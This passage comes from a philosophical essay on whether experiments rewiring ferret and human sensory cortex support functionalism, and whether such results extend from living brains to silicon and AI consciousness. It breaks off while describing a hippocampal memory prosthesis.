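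Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro treats a function and its realizer as properties of the same thing. Gillett holds that the properties of a whole can depend on different properties of its parts. Two cortical areas might therefore respond to edges in the same way even if their cells and connections produced the response differently. The idea is coherent, but someone would have to find such a difference in the ferrets.

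### Noë's claim and Aizawa's objection

In *Out of Our Heads* (2009), Alva Noë drew another conclusion from the ferrets. He wrote that the character of experience can vary while the neural activity underlying it stays the same, and called this "the basic lesson of Sur's studies". His claim requires almost the opposite of multiple realization. A defender of multiple realization compares the rewired area with normal visual cortex and looks for the same experience in different tissue, whereas Noë compares it with normal auditory cortex and claims to find a different experience with the same neural activity.

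Kenneth Aizawa objected on the blog The Bounds of Cognition that the surgery had changed the internal structure of the auditory cortex. Aizawa (2010) develops the objection in *Consciousness*, citing the visual map and the patches of angle-preferring cells that Sur's laboratory found.

These findings count against Noë because the rewired area no longer works like normal auditory cortex. They also make multiple realization harder to defend because the area has become more like normal visual cortex. Noë's view and multiple realization would both have had more support if the area's structure had stayed the same.

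Aizawa's objection does not refute the account that Noë developed with Susan Hurley in 2003. Hurley and Noë regarded that account as compatible with neural supervenience, the principle that experience cannot differ without some neural difference. Aizawa points out that Noë's later conclusion departs from this earlier position. Hurley and Noë's question of why a particular neural change should make an experience visual also remains open.

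An identity theorist may not yet need to explain how a neural process produces an experience. Aizawa observes that people knew for thousands of years that the sun produces light before anyone discovered nuclear fusion. We could similarly have good evidence that the process produces the experience before we understand how. The ferret experiments provide only part of that evidence, because the animals' circuits and behaviour changed but the character of their experience remains uncertain.

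### Plasticity as evidence for identity

In *Evaluating the evidence for multiple realization*, Polger (2009) argues that examples of plasticity do not show the kind of neural variation that would refute the identity theory. Maimon and Hemmo make the stronger claim that plasticity supports the theory. They argue that the brain adapts through mechanisms it already had, so its states before and after the change share something physical.

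Maimon and Hemmo discuss recovery from a stroke that damages language areas in the left hemisphere. Over the following months, matching areas in the right hemisphere become active during language tasks. The language network already extended across both hemispheres, and the left side had been inhibiting the right until the stroke removed that inhibition. The recovery is therefore not a case of the same function in new tissue, though it can look like one. Recovery that depends on the right hemisphere is also limited. Later improvement comes mainly when surviving parts of the left hemisphere resume their former function, and people who have lost all the language areas of the left temporal lobe usually have lasting difficulties. Maimon and Hemmo conclude that the function returns to the extent that the original mechanism does.

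Their argument about Braille starts from the blindfolded volunteers, whose visual cortex apparently began responding to touch through existing connections. They then consider whether a blind reader's experience is visual. If it is, the same activation of visual cortex produces vision in blind and sighted people, so the experience has only one physical realization. If it isn't, two kinds of experience accompany the same activation, which would violate supervenience. They extend this reasoning to blind people who navigate by echoes and to users of The vOICe.

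The second half of this argument treats activity in the same area as the same neural state. A scan can show that two people's visual cortex is active even if different cells are firing and sending signals to different places. Maimon and Hemmo acknowledge that brain imaging measures neural activity only indirectly. So when a blind reader feels dots and a sighted reader sees print, their neural states could differ along with their experiences. Identity theorists have good reason to prefer this description, because magnetic pulses over the visual cortex have made some blind people feel a touch rather than see a light.

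Maimon and Hemmo also set a high standard for multiple realization, requiring that the realizers share no relevant physical property. They rely on Flat Physicalism, a version of the identity theory that Meir Hemmo developed with Orly Shenker from the physics of heat. The temperature of an ideal gas is the average kinetic energy of its particles, and very different arrangements can have the same average. Two particles with 1 and 5 units of energy have an average of 3, as do two particles with 3 units each. On this theory, a mental state is likewise a physical property that otherwise different brain states share.

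This explains how an identity theorist can accept a great deal of neural variation, but the shared property must be specific to the kind of experience. Release from inhibition can help an area respond to language in one person and to touch in another, so it cannot be identical to either kind of experience. A property identical to seeing would have to be present whenever an animal sees and absent when it only hears. Maimon and Hemmo leave it to neuroscience to identify such properties. Until it does, shared mechanisms are only weak evidence for identity.

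They do not discuss the ferrets, which fit their argument less well than the blindfolded volunteers do. The retina's route to the auditory thalamus formed only after the operation, so the ferrets were not simply using an old connection. Its growth did rely on existing mechanisms, since activity also shapes developing circuits in normal animals. An identity theorist can appeal to those mechanisms, but they explain how the cortex developed and do not establish whether it now sees in the same way as visual cortex.

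### Figdor's defence from degeneracy

Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that neuroscientists already have a workable concept of multiple realization in degeneracy, the biological term for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Different antibodies, for example, can bind to the same molecule. Figdor applies the term to cognitive functions that different brain structures can support, whether in one person, in different people or in one person at different times. Duplicates do not count, so having two kidneys is not multiple realization.

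Her best example comes from Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who compared brain scans of healthy people and patients performing tasks that involve meaning, such as naming pictures. The patients had damage in areas that were active in the healthy group, yet they performed at normal levels with entirely different areas active. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy group was necessary for the tasks. This example avoids one of the objections to the ferret case, because the patients performed as well as people without brain damage.

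Figdor describes measuring degeneracy by the smallest number of areas that must be damaged before performance suffers. The lesions in the ferret experiment resemble this measurement, and they showed that the new route from the eye was enough without the old one. To show that the old route was also enough without the new one, researchers would need to remove the auditory cortex first in another rewired animal.

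Figdor accepts that degeneracy does not guarantee multiple realization. A person can read a word by recognising it as a whole or by sounding it out. If these count as different cognitive functions, they are not two realizations of one function. She suggests a cautious rule that different structures must carry out the same strategy, or at least the same step in it, to count as multiple realization. It is unclear whether the ferrets satisfy this rule, because their auditory cortex may have detected lights without using its new map of angles.

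Polger and Shapiro accept that some cases of degeneracy might be multiple realization, but think that Figdor's hypothesis is compatible with the identity theory. The patients' scans are consistent with this view, because they show that different areas were active but not whether those areas worked in different ways. Figdor's examples make multiple realization a reasonable scientific hypothesis, but confirming it would require studying the mechanisms more closely.

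### How the answer depends on grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realization seems plausible because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. A philosopher may say that a human and an octopus are both hungry, despite large differences in how they behave, and then treat much smaller differences between brains as enough to make their brain states different. Neuroscientists often group brain areas across species the way psychologists group mental states. Bechtel and Mundale claim that the apparent cases of multiple realization disappear if we describe mental states and brain states at the same level of detail.

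Figdor replies that scientists also use very fine descriptions of the brain. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, whose account of degeneracy she adopts, seem to count two structures as different if they differ in a single connection. She adds that neuroscientists treat the similarity of areas in different species as a hypothesis, and that some expect to find more differences as they learn more. But she agrees that the debate becomes trivial if each side can choose any grain it likes.

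She also points out that researchers identify visual areas by several criteria, including cell structure, connections, maps of the visual field and function. The rewired ferret area is visual by its map, but its input comes from the auditory part of the thalamus. When the criteria conflict, nobody can decide in advance which should take priority.

Leaving detail out of a description also does not create a case of multiple realization. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro note that physicists describe balls rolling down slopes without mentioning many of the balls' properties, yet nobody infers that the balls' acceleration is multiply realized. "Detects light" similarly leaves out detail about what visual cortex does. The description also applies to the rewired cortex, but that does not show that the two areas detect light in different ways.

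The ferret results give different answers at three grains.

| Grain | Comparison of function | Comparison of tissue at a similar grain | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling light from sound | The same | Both are sensory cortex that receives signals from the retina | One realization |
| Acuity | Lower in the rewired pathway | Cells cover larger areas, and the input comes mostly from different retinal cells | Both function and tissue differ |
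| Single-neuron tuning | Similar preference for angles | Cortical cells with similar local connections | One realization, unless the tuning arises differently |

At the coarsest of these grains, the ferret performs the same function with both areas, since it classes lights with other lights rather than with sounds, whichever area processes them. The tissue seems different if we call one area auditory cortex and the other visual cortex, but this is the mismatch in grain that Bechtel and Mundale criticise. The difference disappears if we describe both as sensory cortex that receives signals from the retina. But that description identifies the tissue partly by what causes its activity, which is part of its functional role, so an identity theorist who relies on it has moved closer to functionalism.

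Acuity gives a different result because the function no longer matches. Researchers could correct for this by blurring the stripes shown to the normal hemisphere until the ferrets do equally well on both sides. If the two cortical areas then processed the stripes in clearly different ways, the ferrets would come much closer to passing Polger and Shapiro's test. If both areas processed the stripes the same way, the original difference in acuity probably came from the input.

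The closest match between the rewired area and visual cortex is in their cells' tuning to particular angles. This could still be multiple realization if the tuning arose differently in each area, for example mainly from the arrangement of incoming fibres in visual cortex but from connections between cortical cells in the rewired area. The two areas have similar local connections, which makes such a difference less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if the difference exists, it would be between two ways of producing a cell's response, and one cell's preference for an angle is not a mental state.

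None of these results refutes C1, the claim that the character of experience depends on functional role and not on cortical area. But a functionalist who wants to extend C1 to other materials would benefit from a case in which the mechanism differed and the experience stayed the same, and the ferret experiments have not yet provided one.

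## What the step from one brain to silicon requires

The argument needs P4, the premise that what holds across cortical areas also holds across materials, to get from brains to computers. Even if a ferret did see with auditory cortex, and that cortex worked quite differently from visual cortex, the ferret would still have a living brain. A defender of P4 would therefore have to explain why the result should extend to a machine without one.

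### What the cases changed and what they left alone

The cases mainly changed which cortical area handled a signal, where the signal came from, and what the person or animal used it for, but much more stayed the same.

| Property | Cases that changed it |
|---|---|
| Cortical area | Rewired ferrets, blind Braille readers |
| Source of the input | Rewired ferrets, blind Braille readers, camera-to-touch devices |
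| Task | Blind people's visual cortex, camera-to-touch devices |
| Living neurons | None |
| The chemicals neurons use to signal | None |
| Metabolism, by which cells obtain energy and rebuild themselves | None |
| Layered cortex | None |
| A living body for the brain to regulate | None |
| The rest of a conscious brain | None |

An amputee's brain still keeps a body alive, and living neurons still respond to the artificial signals from a visual implant. Only experiments that replace neurons with other material change anything listed in the lower part of the table.

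If a property never changes in a set of experiments, the experiments cannot show whether it is essential or irrelevant. For example, if a plant thrives in one sunny window and then in another, we learn that it does not need a particular window, but not whether it needs light.

Researchers also assumed that the subject in every case was conscious, so none of the cases tested what makes a subject conscious at all. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) separates the biological factors that affect which experiences someone has from those that affect whether they are conscious. Saad points out that only the latter bear on whether an AI system could be conscious.

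A functionalist might reply that if functional role explains every difference in what experiences are like, it would be simplest to let it also explain whether there is any experience. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory to another, but it is not evidence from the cases themselves. Living tissue might be needed for any experience at all, with role then determining what the experience is like, in the way that a radio needs power to play anything and its tuning determines which station it plays.

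### A numerical illustration

Invented probabilities can show how much the cases should change the view of someone who starts undecided. Take three hypotheses about what experience depends on, each with a starting probability of one third: the cortical area, living neural tissue in general, or role alone. Suppose the probability of cortical deference, in which experience takes on the character of the new input, is only 0.1 under the area hypothesis and 0.8 under each of the other two. When researchers observe a case of deference, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of deference under that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 1.

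| Hypothesis | Start | Probability of deference | Product | After one case of deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The area matters | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.06 |
| Living neural tissue matters | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.47 |
| Only role matters | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.47 |

The role and tissue hypotheses have both risen from 0.33 to 0.47, because they have shared equally what the area hypothesis lost. The evidence so far therefore doesn't favor the role hypothesis, which would allow for conscious computers, over the tissue hypothesis. A second, independent case of deference would bring both to about 0.50, and further cases could not raise either above that.

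Apparent cases of the opposite result, cortical dominance, would support the area hypothesis but would not distinguish between the other two. If deference and dominance are the only possible results, the probability of dominance is 0.9 under the area hypothesis and 0.2 under each of the others. After one case of each result, the area hypothesis has a probability of 0.22 and the other two have 0.39 each.

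A result favours the tissue or role hypothesis over the other only if the two give it different probabilities. The next table shows the effect of changing those two probabilities while the area hypothesis stays at 0.1.

| Deference if tissue matters | Deference if only role matters | Area, after | Tissue, after | Role, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
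| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The second row might suit someone who thinks that the character of experience depends on the type of local circuit, and that an adult's circuits change slowly. That person should be surprised that, after fairly brief training, a late-blind adult felt a sensation on the tongue when a pulse was applied to the visual cortex. The third row might suit a functionalist who describes roles in great detail. Described in enough detail, the rewired auditory cortex lacks the usual role, so this functionalist had little reason to expect ordinary seeing.

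Neither row helps decide between functionalism and the view that any experience requires living tissue while role determines its character. People who hold that view will always expect the same results from living brains as functionalists do. They disagree with functionalists about systems that are not alive.

### What silicon might lack

Opinion on those systems is divided. In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers. A quarter expected conscious AI within ten years, and 70 per cent expected it by 2100. He names Anil Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Each gives a different account of what a computer is missing.

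Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computer can simulate a rainstorm without anything getting wet. A simulation of a brain would be certain to produce consciousness only if consciousness were a kind of computation, which is the point in dispute.

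Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain continually predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they fail. Some predictions are about the outside world. Others are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth links these purposes to what experiences are like. In his view, vision presents objects in space because visual predictions serve to work out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad because predictions about the body serve to keep it alive.

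Seth then argues that even single cells work to stay alive, constantly rebuilding their own parts and maintaining their own boundaries. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory produces cars but not itself, and a computer does not produce itself either. If experience depends on predictions that are inseparable from this process, then a computer running the same predictions as software lacks something experience requires. Seth connects metabolism with prediction through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems resist disorder, and he acknowledges that researchers still dispute both the principle and the connection.

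Seth's contrast between vision and emotion explains the character of experience by what the predictions are for, which is close to C1, the claim that character follows role. Only the claim about self-production concerns whether there is any experience, and it has less support. Even if cells must maintain themselves to keep working, self-maintenance may not contribute to experience in any other way.

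In published responses to Seth, Leonard Dung and David Reichert objected that conscious AI could be possible even if computational functionalism is false. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* makes the same objection, since other functionalist views and some non-functionalist views also allow for conscious AI. For example, consciousness might depend on a physical property that some chips have.

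Block set out his view in the 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, he distinguishes the computational processes that play causal roles in the brain from the "subcomputational" biological processes that carry them out. He argues that many theories neglect the possibility that these biological processes are necessary for consciousness. Block answers the objection that they are also computations by saying that, at some lower level, there is something that is not a computation.

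One candidate for the biological process that matters to experience is the constant alternation between electrical and chemical signalling, an earlier suggestion of Block's that Godfrey-Smith (2023) discusses in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. An electrical pulse travels along a neuron and releases chemicals at its end, which cause electrical changes in the next neuron. Godfrey-Smith thinks there may be a simple engineering reason for this. A brain that used only chemicals would be slow, and one that used only direct electrical connections might not easily rewire itself through experience. He does not see how the alternation would help to explain experience.

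Godfrey-Smith's own candidate is the large-scale electrical rhythm of a nervous system, which arises partly from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire. He draws on work with fruit flies, including an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, and activity in their brains matched its flicker. The experimenters then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains while they saw the smaller object. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and its flicker became synchronized with the brain's own faster rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second.

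Flies have no cortex, so Godfrey-Smith infers that this kind of activity matters more than the layout of the brain. He also thinks such activity fits how experience seems. At any moment, a person's experience combines what they are attending to with a background of other sensations, bodily feelings and mood, and a pattern spread across the whole brain would naturally respond to all of these at once. He concludes that "AI systems need new hardware", although he thinks it might not have to be alive.

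The fly experiments link the rhythm to attention, so they are weaker evidence about experience. Block also objected to Godfrey-Smith that modern electric lights flicker at frequencies that might disturb the brain's rhythms. If the rhythms mattered so much, the effects on experience should be obvious. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question but did not answer it.

Seth, Block and Godfrey-Smith can all accept that a rewired ferret sees, because its auditory cortex consists of living cells that signal electrically and chemically, in a brain with large-scale rhythms.

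### How much detail a role contains

These disputes assume that we can separate what a brain does from what carries it out. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, rejects that assumption in her keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference. She argues that roles and the things that realize them are inseparable in living, conscious beings, so Block is mistaken to ask which of the two determines consciousness.

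In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao, who remains a functionalist, argues that the functions of a real brain impose so many demands on its materials that few alternatives could meet them. Besides firing, for example, neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes and affects other neurons with no direct connection to the one that released it. A silicon part would need some way to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an enormous number of places. Other brain cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour.

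Seth also cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some nerve impulses serve a metabolic purpose, protecting the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A silicon neuron would have no such chemicals to clear, so it would not need those impulses. But other neurons respond to them, so leaving them out would change what the network does.

Simulating all this chemistry might be possible in theory but infeasible in practice. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a great deal of computing. Speed matters to function because a mental process has to keep pace with the rest of the brain and with the world. For example, a simulation that took a year to reach for a falling cup would not do what a person does.

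Godfrey-Smith adds that there is no such thing as a perfect functional duplicate, only greater or lesser similarity. If one system takes a millisecond longer than another to do something, they differ slightly in what they do. David Chalmers has replied that an artificial part need only stay within a neuron's normal range, because random noise means that the neuron itself never gives exactly the same response twice. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so small differences would accumulate even if each response fell within that range.

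Cao questions whether silicon could have the same functional organisation as a brain, though she does not deny that the same organisation would bring the same mental state. If it could not, C2, the claim that a silicon system with the right role would have the experience, could be true without applying to any machine that anyone could build.

Functionalists can reply that much of this detail may be irrelevant to experience, and the ferret results partly support them. If the ferrets see despite the irregular map in their rewired cortex, seeing doesn't require a regular map, and a coarser description of the role is enough. But visual and auditory cortex share nitric oxide, astrocytes and metabolism, so the results don't show whether those details matter.

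The range of possible replacements also depends on what we want to replace. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about artificial systems that reproduce a single narrow capacity, such as networks that recognise objects, because far fewer functional details matter to that capacity. Her doubts are about reproducing a person's whole mental life.

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), considers feasibility rather than possibility in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description rich enough to explain its behaviour could feasibly run on a fundamentally different material. She argues that brains fail this test because evolution favoured efficient solutions that exploit the specific properties of cells. A brain runs on about 17 watts, whereas a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, over 100,000 times as much.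 Zoe Drayson's objection to such arguments is that a computation is an abstract formal system and so does not depend on any particular material, even if each material carries it out differently. Chirimuuta replies that nobody has shown that the brain implements a formal system. Her argument concerns cognitive performance, so even if it succeeds, a less efficient machine might still have experiences.

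### Ruling silicon out or making it less likely

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of force among such objections. The weakest count against computational functionalism without ruling out consciousness in a digital system. Intermediate objections, if correct, would show that there are serious practical obstacles to giving a digital system the right structure, and the strongest would show that a digital system cannot be conscious.

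They also sort objections by whether each concerns a system's inputs and outputs, the procedure it follows, or its physical construction. The same objection can fit more than one category. For example, the objection that neuroscientists focus too much on nerve impulses could mean that chemistry itself matters, that the brain's processing has to be continuous rather than digital, or that this processing is too complex for a digital computer to finish in a reasonable time.

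The table applies the distinction between degrees to the views described so far.

| View | What today's computers lack | Verdict on them | What might qualify instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth, if life is necessary | Metabolism and self-production | Cannot be conscious | A machine that is in some sense alive |
| Seth, if only certain physical processes are necessary | Continuous fields, exact timing or similar processes | Cannot be conscious without them | Hardware that has those processes |
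| Block | The biological processes beneath the computation | Cannot be conscious if those processes are necessary | Depends on which processes matter |
| Godfrey-Smith | Large-scale electrical rhythms | Need different hardware, whatever program they run | Brain-like hardware, perhaps not alive |
| Cao | Much of the brain's functional detail | Unlikely to share the full range of human mental states | Something much more like a brain |
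| Chirimuuta | The efficiency of living cells | Unlikely to match the brain's performance | Living neurons or new methods of computing |

Saad proposes that the claim that matters most to the possibility of AI consciousness is what he calls the biological requirement, which is that in a world with our laws of nature, having an experience requires having a biological state. A view rules out conscious AI on purely biological grounds if and only if it implies this claim. Godfrey-Smith's view does not imply it if suitable hardware need not be alive. Seth's view implies it if only living things can be conscious, though he allows that such things might not be made of carbon compounds.

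The biological requirement is weaker than the mind–brain identity theory, so it could survive even if the rewiring cases completely refuted that theory. Experience might depend on a biological state together with something else, such as a role or a relation to the environment. Or it might depend only on a role that nothing except a living brain can perform, which would go further than Cao's doubts and rule silicon out.

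Saad also explains why studies of human brains have little immediate bearing on AI. Even if researchers found a neural state that accompanied every human experience, a functional state might accompany every experience too, and a computer might have that functional state. A computer might also be conscious because of some silicon state that no human could have. The same point applies to rewiring, since finding that no particular cortical area is necessary for seeing leaves open whether a biological state is necessary.

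### Aliens and failed candidates

In the draft paper *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that several kinds of material can support consciousness. Their argument does not rely on brains at all. They think Cao, Block and Seth concentrate too much on humanlike experience, when the experiences of aliens or future AI systems might be very different from ours.

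Pober and Schwitzgebel start by assuming that at least a thousand technological civilisations have existed in the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. Many scientific estimates are far higher. Some of these civilisations probably arose from a chemistry substantially different from ours. Their inhabitants would behave in sophisticated ways, and it would be strange if humans were among the lucky few such beings that are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel call this the Copernican principle of consciousness, after the astronomer who removed the Earth from the centre of the universe.

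Readers of Schwitzgebel's *New Paper in Draft*, a blog post about the argument, objected that nobody has observed even one such civilisation. One reader assigned a probability of 0.3 to the premise about a thousand civilisations and 0.2 to the premise that some of them have minds made of different material. If the second figure assumes that the first premise is true, the probability that both are true is 0.06. Schwitzgebel replied that almost all reasoning rests on uncertain premises, and that the estimates reflect evidence such as how quickly life began on Earth. The low figure does not count against consciousness in other materials, which would be possible even if no aliens existed.

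A more important limit is that the aliens would presumably be alive. They would have evolved and would have to maintain themselves, so Seth could accept that they were conscious. The argument counts against the view that consciousness needs the particular chemistry of life on Earth, but not the view that it needs life.

Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree about AI. According to Universe Today, Pober warns that even if some other materials can support consciousness, silicon may not. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we stop requiring human biology, it becomes harder to exclude silicon just for being silicon. But he is cautious about present systems. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, which he wrote with Pober, argues against attributing consciousness to machines designed to mimic its superficial signs, including current language models.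 An alien's conversation would be better evidence of experience than a chatbot's, because nobody trained the alien to sound like a conscious human.

Rewiring suggests another argument against special materials, an inductive one on which each failed candidate for a special tissue should make us less confident in the next. James thought that experience depended on particular places in the cortex, and the ferrets and blind Braille readers are evidence against that. If the cortex as a whole also turned out to be unnecessary, as Godfrey-Smith's flies might suggest, two candidates would have failed.

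A second invented example shows where this reasoning goes wrong. In it, the role hypothesis has a probability of one third, and four rivals have a probability of one sixth each: a particular area, layered cortex, electrical and chemical signalling, and metabolism.

| | Role | Each remaining candidate | All remaining candidates together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| After one candidate fails | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
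| After two candidates fail | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The failures make it less likely that any of the candidates is right and more likely that the role hypothesis is. But they also make each surviving candidate more likely. Confidence in the next candidate should fall only if the failures have something in common that also affects it. Saad mentions one possibility, that evidence of consciousness in unexpected places might suggest that the conditions for it are liberal. A weakness shared by the reasons for each candidate would also lower confidence. But James reasoned from what people feel when something excites a nerve or a place in the cortex, whereas Seth reasons from what living things must do to survive, so the failure of James's candidate is little evidence against Seth's.

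### One learning algorithm

The ferrets' auditory cortex developed a map of the visual field when it received signals from the eye, so perhaps every part of the cortex runs the same general learning algorithm and specialises according to its input. Artificial neural networks also start with little built-in knowledge and specialise through training. If a general learning algorithm makes a brain capable of experience, a network with a similar algorithm might be capable of it too.

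The evidence for the first step is mixed. The host tissue and retinal activity also helped shape the ferrets' new pathway, and the shared algorithm might be limited to primary sensory areas.

Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, extends the idea of general learning to AI. He relies on the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who holds that over 90 per cent of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that learn from scratch. Hammond adds that the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and an adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so genes could not specify each connection. He argues that systems that learn efficiently from similar data tend to arrive at similar solutions. For example, networks trained on pictures learn to detect edges first and more complex things later, much as the visual system does.

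He also cites a study in which researchers gave written captions of scenes to a language model trained only on text. The model's internal representations closely matched activity in the visual cortex of people looking at the scenes. For Hammond, this shows that a model can learn a lot of brain-like structure from language, but that such a match is weak evidence about experience. If the match were enough to establish the character of an experience, the model would see the scenes, even though it had no eyes and received only text.

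A common learning algorithm could not explain why hearing differs from seeing, and neither could the basic operations that auditory and visual cortex may share. Learning also does not require experience. The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Hammond's essay quotes Mason and Lavery (2022), who report that even spinal cords disconnected from the brain can learn to associate one stimulus with another. Hammond thinks that most kinds of AI are not conscious, although they learn. He suggests that experience also requires a model of oneself and of one's own attention, as well as states that matter to the system as pleasure and pain do. His case therefore rests on these further functions, and on his view that an AI as capable as a person at the tasks for which people need consciousness would probably need something like it too.

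At that point he has to assume what P4 asserts. He argues that the mind is like software, and that the colours and sounds we experience, like a phantom limb, belong to a simulation that the brain runs. Seth could agree that the brain constructs the phantom limb and still deny that a computer could do the same.

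## Experiments that replace neurons with other material

P4 is the premise that what holds across cortical areas also holds across materials, and testing it requires experiments that change the material. Existing experiments range from replacing one species' neurons with another's to putting electronics inside the brain. So far, the materials least like ordinary neurons have replaced the smallest parts of the brain.

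### Rat neurons in mice

In *Functional sensory circuits built from neurons of two species*, Throesch, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) injected rat stem cells into very early mouse embryos. The cells grew into neurons throughout the mice's brains, and in the cortex they developed on the mouse's timetable instead of the rat's slower one. To find out whether the rat neurons could take over a function, the researchers used mice whose own odour-detecting neurons in the nose did not work. In some mice a toxin killed these neurons, and in others a different toxin left them alive but unable to pass on signals.

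The researchers then hid a cookie and timed how long each mouse took to find it. Rat neurons helped mice whose own smell neurons had died find the cookie, though donor neurons from other mice helped more. Rat neurons did not help the mice with silenced neurons, although signals from the rat cells reached the smell cortex in both groups. This may be because the silenced cells still competed with the rat cells for connections.

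The rat neurons differed from the mouse neurons they replaced. Rats have about 100 more kinds of odour receptor than mice, and the rat fibres mostly formed their own clusters in the mouse's olfactory bulb, the first relay for smell. Throesch and colleagues suggest that mice with these neurons might detect odours that other mice cannot. A cookie might therefore smell different to them, but this could be because the rat neurons function differently, not because they came from a rat.

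In a companion study, Jia Huang and others replaced much more of the brain by growing forebrain tissue from rat cells in mice that genetically could not form a forebrain. *Crossing species boundaries in regenerative neuroscience with rat–mouse brain chimeras* (Pluchino and Lombardi, 2024) describes the brains in both studies as functional. If these mice have experiences, a forebrain grown from another species' cells can support them. Hardly anyone had claimed otherwise, since people who think mice are conscious usually think rats are too.

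### Human neurons in rats

Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) used two more distantly related species in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*. They placed human cortical organoids, which are small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, in the somatosensory cortex of rats three to seven days old. The rats lacked the immune cells that would have rejected the organoids. The organoids grew ninefold in volume over three months and received fibres from the rats' thalamus. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, about 54 per cent of the human neurons they had identified fired more.

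The human tissue only loosely resembled ordinary cortex. It had no obvious layers, and its response to whisker stimulation peaked after about 650 milliseconds, whereas rat cortex normally responds within tens of milliseconds.

The researchers also made the human neurons sensitive to blue light and shone light on them through an optical fibre. A thirsty rat got water if it licked during blue light but not during red. After 15 days, eight of nine rats had learned the difference. None of the nine control rats did, although their grafts received the same light, so the eight rats must have been responding to the human neurons' activity. They may have felt something like a touch on the whiskers, or something unfamiliar, or nothing they were conscious of. We cannot tell which from their licking, any more than we could from the ferret's choice of spout.

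The researchers also added the organoids to a working brain rather than replacing any of it. According to *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, a 2025 review, rats with these grafts did no better or worse than others in tests of movement, recognition and learned fear. Later work extended the sensory results to vision. *Organoid Brain-Machine-Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, a 2026 review, reports that many of the human neurons in organoids grafted into the visual cortex of adult rodents responded selectively to flashes or striped patterns.

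### Electronics at the ear and the eye

A cochlear implant takes over from the hair cells of the inner ear, which turn vibration into nerve signals. A processor divides sound from a microphone into frequency bands and sends each band to a different electrode in the cochlea, where it excites the auditory nerve. Implants typically have 12 to 22 electrodes, whereas a healthy cochlea has several thousand hair cells of the kind that send signals to the nerve. Even so, many people who became deaf as adults can hold a telephone conversation using an implant.

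Implant users who remember hearing can describe how the implant compares. Many find voices robotic at first and more natural after some months. People with one implanted ear and one normal ear can compare the two directly. Michael Dorman and others have played speech to the normal ear, altering it until it resembled what the implant produced, and some users have accepted a muffled version as a close match. Silicon can therefore supply the input for an experience that the user recognises as hearing.

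Retinal implants do the same for the light-sensitive cells of the eye. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported a trial of PRIMA in people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. PRIMA is a chip two millimetres wide that sits beneath the retina and receives images from a camera mounted on glasses. Of the 32 participants tested after a year, 26 could read at least two more lines of an eye chart with the device, which can also magnify the image.

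Both kinds of implant pass their signals to living nerve cells, and all later processing is biological. Müller's doctrine predicts the results, because the signals still travel along the usual sensory nerves. A biological naturalist such as Anil Seth can also accept them, because hardly anyone thinks that hearing takes place in the hair cells. Even implants in the visual cortex only add signals to existing tissue and do not replace it.

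### A chip in the hippocampus

The hippocampal memory prosthesis comes closer to replacing part of the brain, because it both receives input from neurons and sends output to them. The hippocampus is necessary for forming memories of events. One of its regions, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1. Theodore Berger and others designed a device that records from CA3, predicts how CA1 should respond, and stimulates CA1 to match.

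The prediction treats each output cell as adding up three influences:

*w*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*).

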